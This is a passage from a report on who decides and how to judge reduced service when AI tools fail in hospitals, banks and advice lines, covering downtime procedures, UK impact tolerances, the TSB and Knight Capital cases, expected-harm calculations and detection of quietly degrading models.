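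A hospital has less control over ambulances. It can ask to go on diversion, but local rules and the ambulance service determine where ambulances go, and federal law still requires the hospital to examine anyone who reaches its emergency department. Diversion also moves the risk to other hospitals. EMS1's *Cyber incident puts N.H. hospital on diversion, stresses another* (2026) reported on December 3 that Monadnock had been diverting ambulances since November 9 and that a neighbour, Cheshire Medical Center, had asked ambulance crews to take noncritical patients elsewhere when that was safe. *Ransomware Attack Associated With Disruptions at Adjacent Emergency Departments in the US* found a similar effect in an earlier attack.

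The order to divert also has to specify which patients it covers. A hospital in Falls City, Nebraska, kept its emergency room open after a cyberattack in October 2026 but sent critical patients elsewhere, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026). Falls City diverted the patients it was least able to treat safely using paper records, whereas Cheshire was trying to keep room for those patients. Sometimes there is no good alternative nearby. EMS1's *Cyberattack forces N.M.'s only Level 1 trauma center to divert ambulances* (2026) describes a diversion from the only hospital in New Mexico with the highest grade of trauma care.

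Crowding in the waiting room may be a poor guide to when diversion is necessary, because a commander who watches only the queue could miss how hard staff are working to keep it short. *Emergency Department Workload and Crowding During a Major Electronic Health Record Breakdown* reports that when the electronic health record failed for several days across a Swedish county of 457,000 people, staff workload rose but the effect on crowding varied.

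### How well do downtime procedures work?

Researchers who searched 80,381 safety reports from American hospitals found 76 that explicitly described an event while a records system was down. Staff had carried out a downtime procedure successfully in 21 (28%). In 35 (46%), staff had not followed the procedure or the hospital had none. Almost half of the 76 reports involved laboratory orders and results, and about one in seven involved medication.

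People file safety reports when something goes wrong, so these figures probably make the procedures look less reliable than they are. The figures also can't be used to measure how often downtime causes harm, and downtime may prevent staff from filing reports. At one hospital in AMC PSO's guidance, an eight-hour failure also affected the reporting system, and the hospital had no paper forms to replace it. Managers learned three days later that a patient had received the wrong drug.

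Staff may not use a downtime procedure even when one exists. Scantlebury, Sheard and colleagues (2021), in *What are the implications for patient safety and experience*, spoke to 16 staff and board members at an English teaching hospital that had lost its pathology system for three weeks. Formal guidance existed, but people relied mostly on informal workarounds. The hospital recorded no harm to patients, but staff disagreed strongly about whether a major incident could have happened.

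Closer checking can find errors that nobody reported. *A review of prescribing & administration errors* (Mehta, Sloss and colleagues, 2019) compared paper drug charts from an unplanned downtime in critical care at King's College Hospital in London with the electronic prescriptions. It found 26 medication errors and one missing allergy among 47 patients. There was no comparison with an ordinary week, so it is hard to know how many of the errors the downtime caused.

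The largest recent study, *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* (Tully, Rao and colleagues, 2025), measured the failure rather than hospitals' response to it. It used external scans of hospitals' internet services from two weeks before and after the update. Among 2,232 hospitals that use Epic, a widely used records system, it detected disruption at 759 (34%). Of 1,098 affected services, 239 (22%) dealt directly with patients, such as those for viewing scans or monitoring babies during labour. More than half were unrelated to care or could not be identified.

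Among the disruptions detected by scans of hospitals' internet addresses, 58% ended within six hours and 8% lasted more than 48 hours. The scans cannot show whether a hospital declared a downtime, whether its staff coped or whether anyone was harmed. If a hospital takes four hours to open its command centre, as ECU did, a typical failure of this kind may be mostly over by then, and until the centre opens patients depend on what the staff on shift are allowed to do without it.

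### Crisis standards of care

A downtime procedure changes how staff work, but it does not lower the legal standard of care they must meet. For disasters, American health officials use a separate framework with three levels, from the Institute of Medicine (now the National Academy of Medicine). In conventional care, a hospital uses its normal staff, space and supplies as usual. In contingency care, it departs from normal practice, perhaps by moving clinic nurses to the wards, but patients still get functionally equivalent care. In crisis care, it can no longer provide equivalent care to everyone, so it tries to do the most good for the whole population with what it has. Rationing ventilators is the best-known example.

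Conventional care needs no declaration, and a hospital's own leaders can generally decide to move to contingency care. But under the Institute's definition, a state government formally declares crisis care. Idaho's health department did so in September 2021, first in the north and then statewide, when Covid patients overwhelmed the hospitals.

The declaration can legally protect staff who act in good faith, though details vary by state and such laws commonly exclude gross negligence. The federal health secretary can also waive some Medicare requirements, but only after the president has declared an emergency or disaster and the secretary has declared a public health emergency. Medicare's emergency rule requires hospitals to plan for working under such a waiver. A hospital that declares a downtime on its own authority gets neither the legal protection nor the waivers, so a nurse who makes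 a mistake on a paper chart remains subject to ordinary negligence law.

Losing an AI tool at one hospital would almost certainly not justify crisis standards of care, because staff could usually provide equivalent care more slowly and other hospitals could take some of the patients. A failure that affected many hospitals at once might justify them. Suppose every emergency department in a state relied on the same triage model and had cut its triage nurses, and the provider withdrew the model for two weeks during a flu epidemic. There might then be too few nurses to see everyone in time, and the state could reasonably declare crisis standards of care.

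However, the justification would be a shortage of nurses that the hospitals had partly created. A state could therefore protect the nurses who had to choose between patients but not the executives who had cut nursing staff. The question would hardly arise in a failure that lasts only hours, since a state would be unlikely to act before the model came back.

### When the failing system is an AI tool

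AI tools that rely on the health record can fail during a downtime. A model that uses vital signs from the record receives no new data once nurses write them on paper. Depending on its design, it may stop or keep scoring patients from old data. Whoever declares the downtime therefore gives up those tools too, perhaps without realizing it, so the procedure should list them.

Losing automatic warnings during downtime can harm patients. A nurse quoted by AMC PSO describes a patient who came in with a blood clot during a downtime and was already taking a drug that strengthens the effect of the blood thinner Coumadin. When a doctor ordered Coumadin, no alert appeared. Blood tests took longer than usual, and the patient developed internal bleeding. The hospital's pharmacy later set up closer checks on high-risk drugs during downtime. The missing alert came from ordinary software, but losing an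 AI warning would leave the same gap.

Hospitals seem less prepared for the AI to fail while the health record still works. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) cites an American Medical Association survey that put AI adoption among physicians at 81%. ONC's *SAFER Guides* (2025) describes AI as a key addition to the guide on organizational responsibilities, but none of the 13 practices in the downtime guide, which staff would be more likely to consult during a failure, mentions AI tools. Dean Sittig and Hardeep Singh, two of the guides' primary authors, argued separately in the medical journal JAMA that hospitals should authorize designated staff to turn off a malfunctioning AI system at any hour and give them written instructions. Even with that authority in place, someone would still have to decide how patients get safe care without the tool.

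No hospital appears to have published a downtime procedure that names who decides when to move to downtime for an AI tool. *Digital Specimen Tracking- and ISO 15189-Oriented Risk Management in Anatomic Pathology*, a study of expert opinion in western Austria, recommends explicitly assigning responsibility for "go/no-go" decisions during downtime, but it concerns systems that track tissue samples. *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) describes a nurse who spends a week looking for someone able to override the hospital's AI scheduling system and finds nobody. The nurse is a composite of several real ones, so the story illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

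The right person to decide probably depends on the tool. Some doctors use AI that listens to an appointment and drafts the notes. If it fails, the doctor notices at once and types the notes instead, so the main loss is time. Each doctor can safely decide to do this alone, but a clinic manager may have to cut some of that day's appointments. If the tool keeps running but leaves out allergies, the doctor who reviews the notes may catch the error, and should be able to stop using the tool without asking anyone.

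Image-prioritization tools move urgent scans, such as a suspected bleed in the brain, to the top of a radiologist's list. If the tool stops, radiologists still read every scan, but an urgent one may wait behind routine ones. This hardly matters when three scans are waiting at night, but it might when there are eighty. The radiologist in charge could go back to ordering the list by the urgency the referring doctors assigned, and ask emergency doctors to phone about anyone they are worried about. An unnoticed drop in the tool's accuracy is more dangerous than a complete stop, because a bleed that the tool misses may be placed below scans it wrongly marks as urgent. For this reason, the radiologist should be free to turn off the sorting on suspicion alone.

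Deterioration alerts are the hardest case. They come from models that monitor patients' records and warn staff when someone on a ward may be getting worse. On a quiet night, a broken model can look the same as a working one because neither sends an alert. The usual replacement is for nurses to measure vital signs more often and calculate a warning score by hand, which takes them away from other work. The charge nurse on one ward can order extra checks for a few patients, but covering the whole hospital requires someone who can move staff between wards or stop admissions. At night that is often the nursing supervisor, who would need the authority to order the checks and a way of learning that the model had failed.

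The supervisor can also leave an unreliable model running and add the manual checks. This could be safer than turning it off, because the model may still catch some patients whom busy nurses would miss. It works only if staff on every ward know that the absence of an alert no longer means a patient is stable. If the model is sending so many false alarms that nurses cannot get to the sick patients, turning it off is probably safer.

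There is little evidence yet on how often any of this happens. In August 2026 ECRI, an American patient-safety organization, opened its problem-reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). The reports should help hospitals learn which tools fail and how, but staff can only report the failures they notice.

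## How do financial firms set and test the reduction they will accept?

British banks and insurers must quantify in advance how much disruption they can bear, whereas hospitals mostly work this out once a downtime has begun. Since March 2022, these firms have had to set an impact tolerance for each important service, meaning the maximum disruption to it that they have decided they can tolerate. They had until March 2025 to make sure they could stay within those limits.

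### From a list of services to a tested limit

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers, sets out the method in *SS1/21 Operational resilience*. For example, a hypothetical bank sends 600,000 payments a day for its customers and uses an AI model to check each one for fraud.

The bank starts by identifying its important business services. These are services that people outside the bank use and whose disruption could threaten the bank itself or, for the largest firms, the country's financial stability. Sending payments would qualify. The bank also has to make its fraud checks resilient because no payment can leave without them, even though they are internal work and wouldn't qualify on their own.

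It then maps everything the service needs, including people, processes, technology, buildings and information. The map would show the model, its provider and the cloud service it runs on. It would also show an older rules engine, which holds any payment that breaks a fixed rule, and the forty analysts who review those payments. If the firm listed only "fraud system", nobody would see that every payment depends on one outside company.

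To set the tolerance, the bank assumes that a disruption has already happened and ignores its cause and likelihood. It considers longer and longer outages until it reaches the point where any further downtime would endanger the bank. The tolerance must include a length of time, may include a volume or value of transactions, and must hold at the busiest times. The invented bank might decide that payments must never stop for more than four hours or run below 60% of normal volume for more than a day, even on payday. A tolerance covers a single disruption, so a model that failed for three hours every Friday would stay within it each time.

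Finally, the bank tests itself against severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose the provider withdraws the model at noon on payday, and the rules engine that takes over holds back 18,000 payments a day. The analysts can clear only 2,000 of them. The bank still sends 97% of its payments, well within its tolerance, but the queue grows by 16,000 customers a day, including some who are trying to buy a house. The bank could shorten the queue by loosening the rules, but more fraud would get through.

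The PRA also wants firms to test scenarios in which they expect to exceed their tolerance. The board and senior managers must then judge, before any such emergency occurs, whether that failure would be acceptable, and be able to explain their reasoning to supervisors.

### What the board approves and what staff decide

The board must approve and regularly review the list of important services, the tolerance for each, and a written self-assessment. Together, its members must know enough to challenge the managers, though they don't need to be technical experts.

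British regulators approve the people who hold certain senior roles. One of these, the chief operations role (SMF24), carries overall responsibility for putting the resilience policy into practice and reporting to the board. Up to three people may share the role if that reflects how the firm works.

The PRA leaves decisions during an incident mostly to the firm. The firm's plans must identify the appropriate decision makers and explain how to reach them and key staff, suppliers and regulators. Decision makers may use tolerances to help them decide, but only alongside other information. If a bank can't trust its data, for example, continuing the service might do more harm than suspending it. The PRA accepts that a firm may then choose not to resume the service within its tolerance, and doesn't want anyone to take an inappropriate action just to meet one. This is more flexible than the EU AI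 Act's duty to suspend a risky system.

Somebody at the invented bank therefore needs the authority to exceed the four-hour tolerance. The bank might let the shift manager switch to the rules engine at any time, and let the head of fraud loosen the rules for a day within a set limit on expected loss. Only the chief operating officer could halt all payments or keep them halted beyond the tolerance. Without a written division of authority, the shift manager might treat the four hours as an allowance, when the board meant them as the point where danger begins.

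### A fine over a supplier's letter

In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with about 5.2 million customers, moved its services to a new computer platform over one weekend. The data arrived intact, but online, mobile and telephone banking failed for many customers, all 550 branches had problems, and some faults lasted for months. The *Final Notice* (2023) gives the Prudential Regulation Authority's reasons for fining Carlos Abarca, TSB's former chief information officer, £81,620, reduced from £116,600 because he settled early.

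The PRA fined Abarca because it concluded that he had not taken reasonable steps to get enough assurance that the platform was ready, not simply because the platform failed. About two weeks before the move, TSB's main technology supplier, which belonged to the same banking group, wrote that it was confident the platform was ready. Some tests were unfinished, and the letter relied partly on assurances with caveats from the supplier's own suppliers. Abarca told colleagues that TSB could rely on the letter but did not explain why, and the board's papers did not include it. The PRA also acknowledged that he had played a key part in postponing the move from an earlier date.

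Abarca held the more general SMF18 role rather than SMF24, but a written statement of his responsibilities covered TSB's information technology and continuity planning. The bank's register also listed him as the owner of the risk that the move would make its systems unstable. The PRA could therefore start with TSB's own documents when it looked for the person accountable. It had already fined the bank itself £18.9 million.

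An executive who accepts an AI provider's word that an older model is ready to take over would be in a similar position. But TSB had months to prepare, while someone who must choose a fallback within ten minutes can't investigate the provider's tests. A regulator would presumably judge only what was reasonable in that time. Still, a bank should test its fallback long before an emergency, and the standard in the TSB case suits that testing well.

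### How the EU's rules compare

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied to banks, insurers and payment firms since January 2025. It makes a firm's management body, usually its board, ultimately responsible for technology risk. The board must approve the firm's continuity policy and its response and recovery plans, and members must keep their knowledge up to date through training. DORA has no equivalent of SMF24, although national laws may hold individuals to account. Firms must assign roles for different kinds of incident, but DORA doesn't specify which role may accept a weaker service, so each firm must decide that itself, as UK firms do.

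Firms must test their continuity plans at least once a year, and again after any substantive change to systems that support critical functions. The tests must include switching to backup systems. Providers replace AI models every few months, so a bank that treated each new model as a substantive change would have to test several times a year. Firms also need plans for leaving the suppliers that support their critical functions. Most of these plans probably assume an orderly departure over months, but Anthropic's customers lost Fable 5 within hours.

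The British method begins with the service that customers would lose and identifies everything that service needs, including staff. DORA begins with technology. It also asks firms to analyse their tolerance for disruption, but much less depends on the result than under the British method. A bank that cut its forty fraud analysts to ten would be more likely to notice the problem under the British method, because it would have listed the analysts among the things the service needs.

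Neither regime guarantees that a plan will work. In *What happens to your bank when AI systems go offline unexpectedly?*, Galletti and Goldman observe that banks' continuity plans can look robust on paper, with manual reviews and fallback queues, and ask whether today's staff could run them at scale. Their opinion article has no data on failed fallbacks, but a bank can find out by testing its own plan.

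### Attack tests and exercises in decision-making

In an attack test, specialists imitate real criminals and try to break into a bank's live systems. Britain's scheme for these tests is called CBEST, and DORA requires firms selected by regulators to run a similar test at least every three years. In a tabletop exercise, executives respond to an invented crisis as it unfolds. American Banker's *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics* notes that such exercises simulate decision-making but don't necessarily touch live servers.

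At the invented bank, an attack test of the fraud checks might show that an intruder could switch off the model. A tabletop exercise might show that three executives each thought one of the others had the authority to halt payments. Neither would show whether the rules engine can handle payday volumes, so the bank also has to run the engine on either a copy of the day's payments or a small share of the real ones. The PRA allows paper assessments, simulations and live tests, but warns that a test should not create a material risk of disruption.

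The whole sector also practises together. The Bank of England's *SIMEX 24* (2024) describes an exercise simulating an infrastructure failure that forced the entire financial sector to shut down and restart. Firms and authorities rehearsed their plan for coordinating a response. The announcement doesn't cover who made which decisions or how long they took.

In November 2025, 38 clearing houses around the world, which stand between buyers and sellers and guarantee their trades, rehearsed the collapse of an imaginary member they all shared. Regulation Tomorrow's *BoE publish key observations and findings* (2026) reports that the Bank of England published its findings in June 2026. But the exercise tested what to do when a firm can't pay its debts, which is a different problem from running a service at reduced capability.

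An older exercise is more informative about who decides. Markets Media's *Bank of England Sector Resilience Exercise* (2019) reports that a simulated cyberattack in November 2018 successfully rehearsed a group of executives, chaired by the Bank, through which the authorities deal with the sector during an incident. This shows where banks and regulators would talk, but not who inside a bank may halt payments. Sector exercises have so far produced little public evidence on who holds that authority.

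An exercise in October 2026 may be more useful for AI, because it simulated disruption at a global cloud provider. The Bank took nearly eleven months to publish its findings from the 2018 exercise, so any lessons from this one may not appear until well into 2027.

### AI in the regulators' scenarios

BusinessWorld's *Britain needs ‘AI stress tests’ for financial services, lawmakers say* reports that in January 2026 the Treasury Committee, a group of MPs, urged regulators to run AI-specific stress tests. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, the Bank's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), replied that the Bank was already analysing AI scenarios and working them into its cyber and operational tests. An industry group that the Bank co-chairs had published two scenarios for firms to use, both about attackers with new AI tools. A separate project is studying whether AI trading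 agents might all sell at once and worsen a market fall.

By July the Bank's governor was more worried. Bailey (2026), in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, argued that AI makes a severe but plausible scenario more severe, because attacks could hit many firms at once and leave less time to recover. Bailey also warned that if AI finds many more weaknesses in software, firms will have to install fixes faster, and hurried fixes can cause outages even without an attack.

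The Bank's 2027 operational stress test will include a scenario based on the most capable AI models, according to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026). The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on coordinating their response to several AI incidents at once. In a survey by the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat their customers, 88% of responding firms expected AI's cyber capabilities to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years.

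Most of these scenarios involve either attackers using AI or AI systems trading in the market. No regulator appears to have run one in which banks lose an AI model that was working well. The cloud exercise comes closest, since a bank that loses its cloud provider also loses any model running there. Banks can also test this loss without waiting for a regulator. The PRA suggests that firms base scenarios on real incidents, including those in other sectors, and the withdrawal of Fable 5 would be a good incident to use.

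American banks have less guidance to follow. Duffus and May note that US regulators revised their guidance on model risk in April 2026 but left out generative AI and AI agents because the technology is new and changing quickly. The regulators expect each bank to rely on its own practices instead.

According to Bailey's letter, the Bank is considering whether the most important services should have a "stand-in facility" that delivers a minimum level of service after a severe failure. This could eventually make a reduced mode compulsory. If regulators adopt the idea, they will also have to decide who may switch a bank over to the facility.

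### When a service is running but wrong

A common objection to impact tolerances is that they count hours of outage, so they miss a system that stays up but gives wrong answers. A failure at Knight Capital, an American broker, involved no AI but shows how much damage such a system can do.

*In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, describes how Knight installed new software in July 2012 on the servers that sent its orders to stock exchanges. A technician missed one of the eight servers, which still held defective code that Knight had stopped using years earlier. When the market opened on August 1, customers' orders activated that code, and the server kept sending orders to the exchanges without registering that the customers' orders had already been filled. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders produced more than four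 million trades, and Knight lost over $460 million.

Knight's systems sent staff 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. After it opened, senior staff saw huge positions building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Their monitoring screen didn't display the limit, and exceeding it didn't stop the orders.

Knight had no procedure for halting the system when it behaved abnormally, and the SEC found that Knight's technology staff needed clear guidance on when to disconnect from the market. The staff tried to repair the fault while the system kept sending orders. They removed the new software from the seven servers where it worked, which activated the old code on those servers too and worsened the problem. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings, and paid $12 million in the first case the SEC (2013) brought under its market access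 rule.

Two lessons carry over to AI. Returning to an earlier version can be the most dangerous step, so somebody has to test it first. The people on shift also need a trigger for giving up on repairs and disconnecting the system. The Bank of England was exploring something similar in July 2026, according to Computer Weekly's *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns* (2026). But a broker can stop more safely than most critical services, because its customers can send their orders through another broker.

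Knight's system was available throughout, so it would not have breached a limit on hours of outage. The PRA's rules partly cover this kind of failure. The PRA treats a service that keeps running with "insufficient integrity" as outside its tolerance, and expects firms to test for that as well as for outages. The gap in the British rules is smaller than the objection implies.

Still, a bank could easily leave the gap open. The PRA doesn't define insufficient integrity, and its examples of extra measures are volumes and values of transactions, not error rates. The PRA's tolerance also marks the point at which the bank itself is in danger, and a model that wrongly refused loans to 3,000 people would be unlikely to threaten a large bank. The FCA requires a separate tolerance based on harm to customers, which can be stricter. In one of the PRA's examples, a firm that looks after investments judges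 that customers would suffer after six hours of disruption, but its own safety would be at risk only after eight.

Some AI may fall under neither tolerance because the service it supports isn't on the list. In the survey that Duffus and May cite, American bankers ranked debt collection as the function where AI poses the greatest risk of harming customers. A bank could probably survive weeks without collecting debts, so it might never set a tolerance for that work.

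### Shelby's four tiers

Shelby proposes to close the gap by adding correctness to the tolerance, so that a model counts as failed once its errors exceed a level the firm set in advance. The invented bank might treat its fraud checks as failed if they miss more than twice the usual share of stolen money. Measuring this in time to act is hard because victims may not report a fraud for days. It is even harder with an outside provider's model, which may change without notice.

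The proposal also rates how important each AI dependency is to a service. It combines this rating with what would remain without the AI in a four-tier grid, which Shelby calls the Criticality-Substitutability Matrix.

| Tier | Importance to the service | What remains without the AI | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Nothing workable | Tell the board, seek assurances from the provider, plan an exit and try to create a fallback |
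| 2 | High | Another model, people or fixed rules | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the switch |
| 3 | Low | Nothing workable | Limit its use and watch for it becoming more important |
| 4 | Low | Another model | Monitor it in the ordinary way |

In one of Shelby's examples, a bank switches from a rules engine to an AI model to monitor its transactions. The model belongs in Tier 2 as long as the bank keeps the engine in working order, but it moves to Tier 1 if the bank retires the engine and has no other way to do the work, even though the model itself has not changed.

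If the model fails, staff can either hold every payment or let payments through unmonitored. Holding them all would soon break the tolerance for payments, and letting them through could help criminals move money. Shelby argues that the bank must either explicitly accept this exposure or pay to reduce it, for example by maintaining backup rules. A bank could enforce this by requiring the SMF24 holder to sign off before anyone retires a fallback for an important service.

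Shelby would give these decisions to the operational resilience team and its accountable senior manager, not to an AI ethics or model-risk committee. That seems right for choosing fallbacks, because the resilience team already has the map of services and the tolerances. The resilience team would still need the model-risk team's data to know when a model's errors had passed the limit.

Shelby proposed the framework using invented examples and did not test it at a real firm. The ratings depend on judgement, so two teams could put the same model in different tiers, and a manager who wanted to avoid the board's attention would have a reason to give a model a low importance rating. Shelby suggests developing a numerical score for the time and effort needed to replace a model. An unrehearsed estimate could also be wrong, so the bank would have to time an actual switch.

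### When many banks share a supplier

Rating each AI use separately can hide how much a bank depends on one provider. In another of Shelby's examples, one provider supplies a bank's customer assistant, its internal office tools and the system that reads new customers' documents. None of these may be critical alone, but if the provider failed, the bank would lose all three at once. If many banks use the same provider, they could all fail or make the same mistake on the same day, and no bank can see how exposed the others are.

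Britain now supervises some of these suppliers directly. The Treasury decides which to designate as critical third parties, generally on the regulators' recommendation, according to the FCA's *Critical third parties*. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) names the first four as Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle, which came under supervision on 13 July 2026. Banks reach some AI models through these firms' clouds, though none of the four is solely an AI developer. The EU has designated 19 technology firms under DORA, according to National Technology News' *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector*.

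Supervision may make these suppliers more reliable, but the PRA still holds a bank responsible if a supplier's failure pushes the bank past its tolerance. Supervision also doesn't create spare computing power. If a popular model became unavailable, dozens of banks might turn to the same second provider within an hour, and that provider might not be able to serve them all. A bank wouldn't discover this by testing its own switch, because the other banks wouldn't be switching at the same time.

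## How can the decision-maker judge which reduced option is acceptable?

When a service loses its AI, a weaker model makes more mistakes and a human queue makes people wait. Switching to either does some harm too, because callers have to repeat themselves and notes go missing. The person with acceptance authority can compare the options by estimating the expected harm of each over the likely length of the disruption:

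H = (E × T) + D(T) + S

- H is the option's total expected harm.
- E is the expected harm from errors in each hour.
- T is the number of hours the disruption is likely to last.
- D(T) is the harm from delay, which depends on how long the queue has had to grow.
- S is the harm from switching to the option and back again.

The option with the lowest H is the least bad, but it may still be unacceptable. A service also needs an upper limit on H, similar to the impact tolerances banks use. Above that limit, it would do better to close or send people elsewhere.

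The decision-maker needs a common unit to compare the different harms. Suppose the medical director of the invented advice line measures them in hours of waiting by urgent callers, and judges that missing one urgent call is as bad as ten of those hours. That is a clinical and moral judgement, and the results depend heavily on it.

### Twenty nurses and 300 calls an hour

The line takes 300 calls an hour, of which 30 are urgent. Its twenty nurses can each handle six calls an hour. Without any model, they clear 120 calls an hour, so the queue grows by 180 an hour. After ten minutes, 30 people are waiting and a new caller will wait 15 minutes. After two hours, 360 are waiting and a new caller will wait three hours.

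The weaker model answers everyone immediately but misses 3% of the urgent calls, or 0.9 an hour. It can also pass the calls it is least sure about to the nurses. If it passes 40%, the nurses get 120 calls an hour, which is their full capacity. That is too many in practice, because calls come in bursts and nurses with no spare time never catch up after a burst. Passing 30% leaves a quarter of their time free. If this catches half of the model's misses, 0.45 an hour remain.

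The table gives H for each option, assuming that switching to nurses alone does 1 unit of harm, switching to the weaker model alone does 2, and switching to the combination does 4 because it is harder to set up. These values also depend on nurses missing nothing and on the usual model answering everyone still waiting when it returns.

| Length of disruption | Nurses alone | Weaker model alone | Weaker model with nurses |
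|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.25 | 3.5 | 4.75 |
| 1 hour | 10 | 11 | 8.5 |
| 2 hours | 37 | 20 | 13 |
| 8 hours | 577 | 74 | 40 |

Harm from errors grows in proportion to time, but harm from the queue grows with the square of time, because more people are waiting and each waits longer. Nurses alone are the best option for failures shorter than about 53 minutes, and the combination is best for longer ones. The weaker model alone is never the best option, but it is better than nurses alone for failures longer than about 66 minutes, which matters if the line's software can't pass calls between the model and the nurses.

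The example probably understates the harm from long waits. When callers are having heart attacks, one three-hour wait does much more harm than twelve fifteen-minute waits. Many callers would also hang up long before the queue reached its full length, which would lower the recorded waiting times without making anyone safer.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) presents a mathematical model of this choice. An AI answers each question or passes it to a limited pool of experts, and the model assigns a penalty to each wrong answer, expert review and case left waiting. The best rule is to pass a case on only if the expected penalty for an AI error exceeds the total penalty for adding a case to the queue, including the delay to later cases. The AI should therefore pass a doubtful call to a nurse when nobody is waiting, but might have to handle the same call itself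 when fifty people are. In tests on medical exam questions, accounting for the queue made no difference when experts could clear each case before the next one arrived, but mattered a great deal when they couldn't. The model assumes that experts are always right and that someone has already set the penalty for each kind of harm.

### When nobody knows how long it will last

At the start of a failure, the manager can only guess T. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the provider will fix the fault in ten minutes and a 20% chance that it will take eight hours. A manager who plans for the more likely case will leave the calls to the nurses. But if the line does this for the whole failure, the expected harm is about 116, compared with about 12 for using the combination from the start, because of the small chance of a very long queue.

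The line can reduce expected harm further, to about 9, by starting with nurses alone and moving to the combination if the model isn't back after twenty minutes. A firm time limit helps more here than a good estimate of the repair time, and providers are often wrong about repair times.

### Who bears the harm

Total harm can hide a very unequal distribution. Suppose one caller in ten speaks little English and half of the weaker model's misses fall on this group. The model then misses 15% of their urgent calls and less than 2% of everyone else's. In a one-hour failure, the model alone and the nurses alone cause almost the same total harm (11 and 10), but the harm from the nurses' queue is spread over all callers, while nearly half of the model's harm falls on a tenth of them. Many people would choose the queue for that reason, and some would still choose it in a failure long enough that the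 model would cause less total harm.

Knowing about the inequality can also lead to a better option. Sending every caller who speaks little English straight to a nurse would halve the misses and require 30 calls an hour. The combination in the table requires 90 calls an hour to do the same.

The line probably wouldn't reflect it, though. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* (Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues, 2026) looked for studies of triage tools used with real patients and found four. None checked whether the tool was less accurate for some groups, although some had collected the data to do so. Some people don't appear in the figures at all. In Britain, some patients have gone without care because an AI receptionist couldn't understand them, according to *Patients Are Skipping Going to the Doctor* (Landymore, 2026).

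### How good are the numbers?

The 3% miss rate is invented, and real rates could be much higher. The tools in Alamoudi and colleagues' review caught between 62.6% and 100% of urgent cases, though the studies defined urgency differently and the 100% figure is based on ten emergencies. All four tools followed fixed rules, so the figures may not apply to newer AI. *Patient-Facing AI System for Symptom Guidance Using Simulated Encounters and Physician Review* reports that a more recent assistant missed 28 of 406 urgent cases, or 6.9%. If the line's weaker model missed 7%, nurses alone would remain the better option for nearly two and a half hours.

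Nurses make mistakes as well. In *A Prospective, Observational Study Evaluating the Impact and Safety*, emergency physicians reviewed 15,196 calls to a nurse line and thought that the nurses' software had underrated the urgency of 10% of them, though the physicians may not always have been right. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Predicting Triage in Emergency Departments* found that an AI chose the same urgency level as senior doctors in 90% of cases, while nurses did so in only 30.3%, but the doctors had all the information and plenty of time, which the nurses lacked.

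If the nurses on the advice line also missed 3% of urgent calls, there would be no reason to make callers wait for a nurse. The advice line therefore has to test its nurses and its fallback model on the same cases, preferably after the nurses have relied on the usual model for some months.

### Detecting a model that is quietly getting worse

The comparison is useless if nobody knows that the usual model has failed. Silent degradation can be hard to detect, even for the company that made the model. In March and April 2026, three changes made Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, worse for some users. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that the company's own tests didn't reproduce the problems at first, and that early complaints were hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. One bug made the tool forget its earlier reasoning, but only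 after a user left a session idle for more than an hour. Detailed user reports eventually led Anthropic to the causes.

The decision-maker can check a reduced option most directly by running test cases with known answers. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running them after every model update, however small. On the advice line, test calls should go through the whole service. They should include awkward cases, such as a caller who stops talking for five minutes and then carries on, because tests that always start a fresh conversation would have missed Anthropic's bug.

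Cheaper checks can show that a provider has changed its model, but not whether the change matters. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes asking a model for a single word and recording the probability it assigned to each possible word. Doing this every hour costs about 14 cents a year. Over more than four months, the method found 37 suspected changes across 189 model services. When the researchers asked providers about changes, two declined to give details. A deployer could use this method to decide when to run its slower, more expensive tests.

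Drift measures compare today's inputs or outputs with past ones. If the share of calls that the model rates urgent falls from 10% to 7% during an afternoon, either the model or the callers have changed. Some methods add up small deviations until the total passes a limit, so a slow decline still sets off an alarm. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a study of 143,049 patients in seven Toronto hospitals, detected harmful changes, including changes in laboratory tests, without waiting to learn what happened to the patients. But a large shift can be harmless, as *Agentic systems in computational pathology* points out. A flu epidemic would greatly change the calls to the advice line but might leave the model as accurate as before.

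How good the answers sound is a misleading measure of whether a reduced option is acceptable. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that models lost accuracy within the first twenty turns of a conversation, while their replies stayed coherent and became more alike. None of the study's early-warning tests worked.

The remaining check is to compare the AI's decisions with human ones. When an AI works alone, nobody sees the cases it got wrong, and Saketos and colleagues note that such a system learns the right answer only for the cases it passes to experts. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists could reread a random sample of the scans that an AI has called normal. The advice line could do the same, but it would find errors slowly. If nurses recheck twenty random calls an hour, about two will be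 urgent, so if the model misses 3% of urgent calls, the nurses will find a miss about once every 17 hours. The rechecking would also take up a sixth of their capacity. Random samples can show over several weeks which groups the model serves badly, but they won't catch a sudden failure overnight.

### False alarms, missed alarms and the threshold

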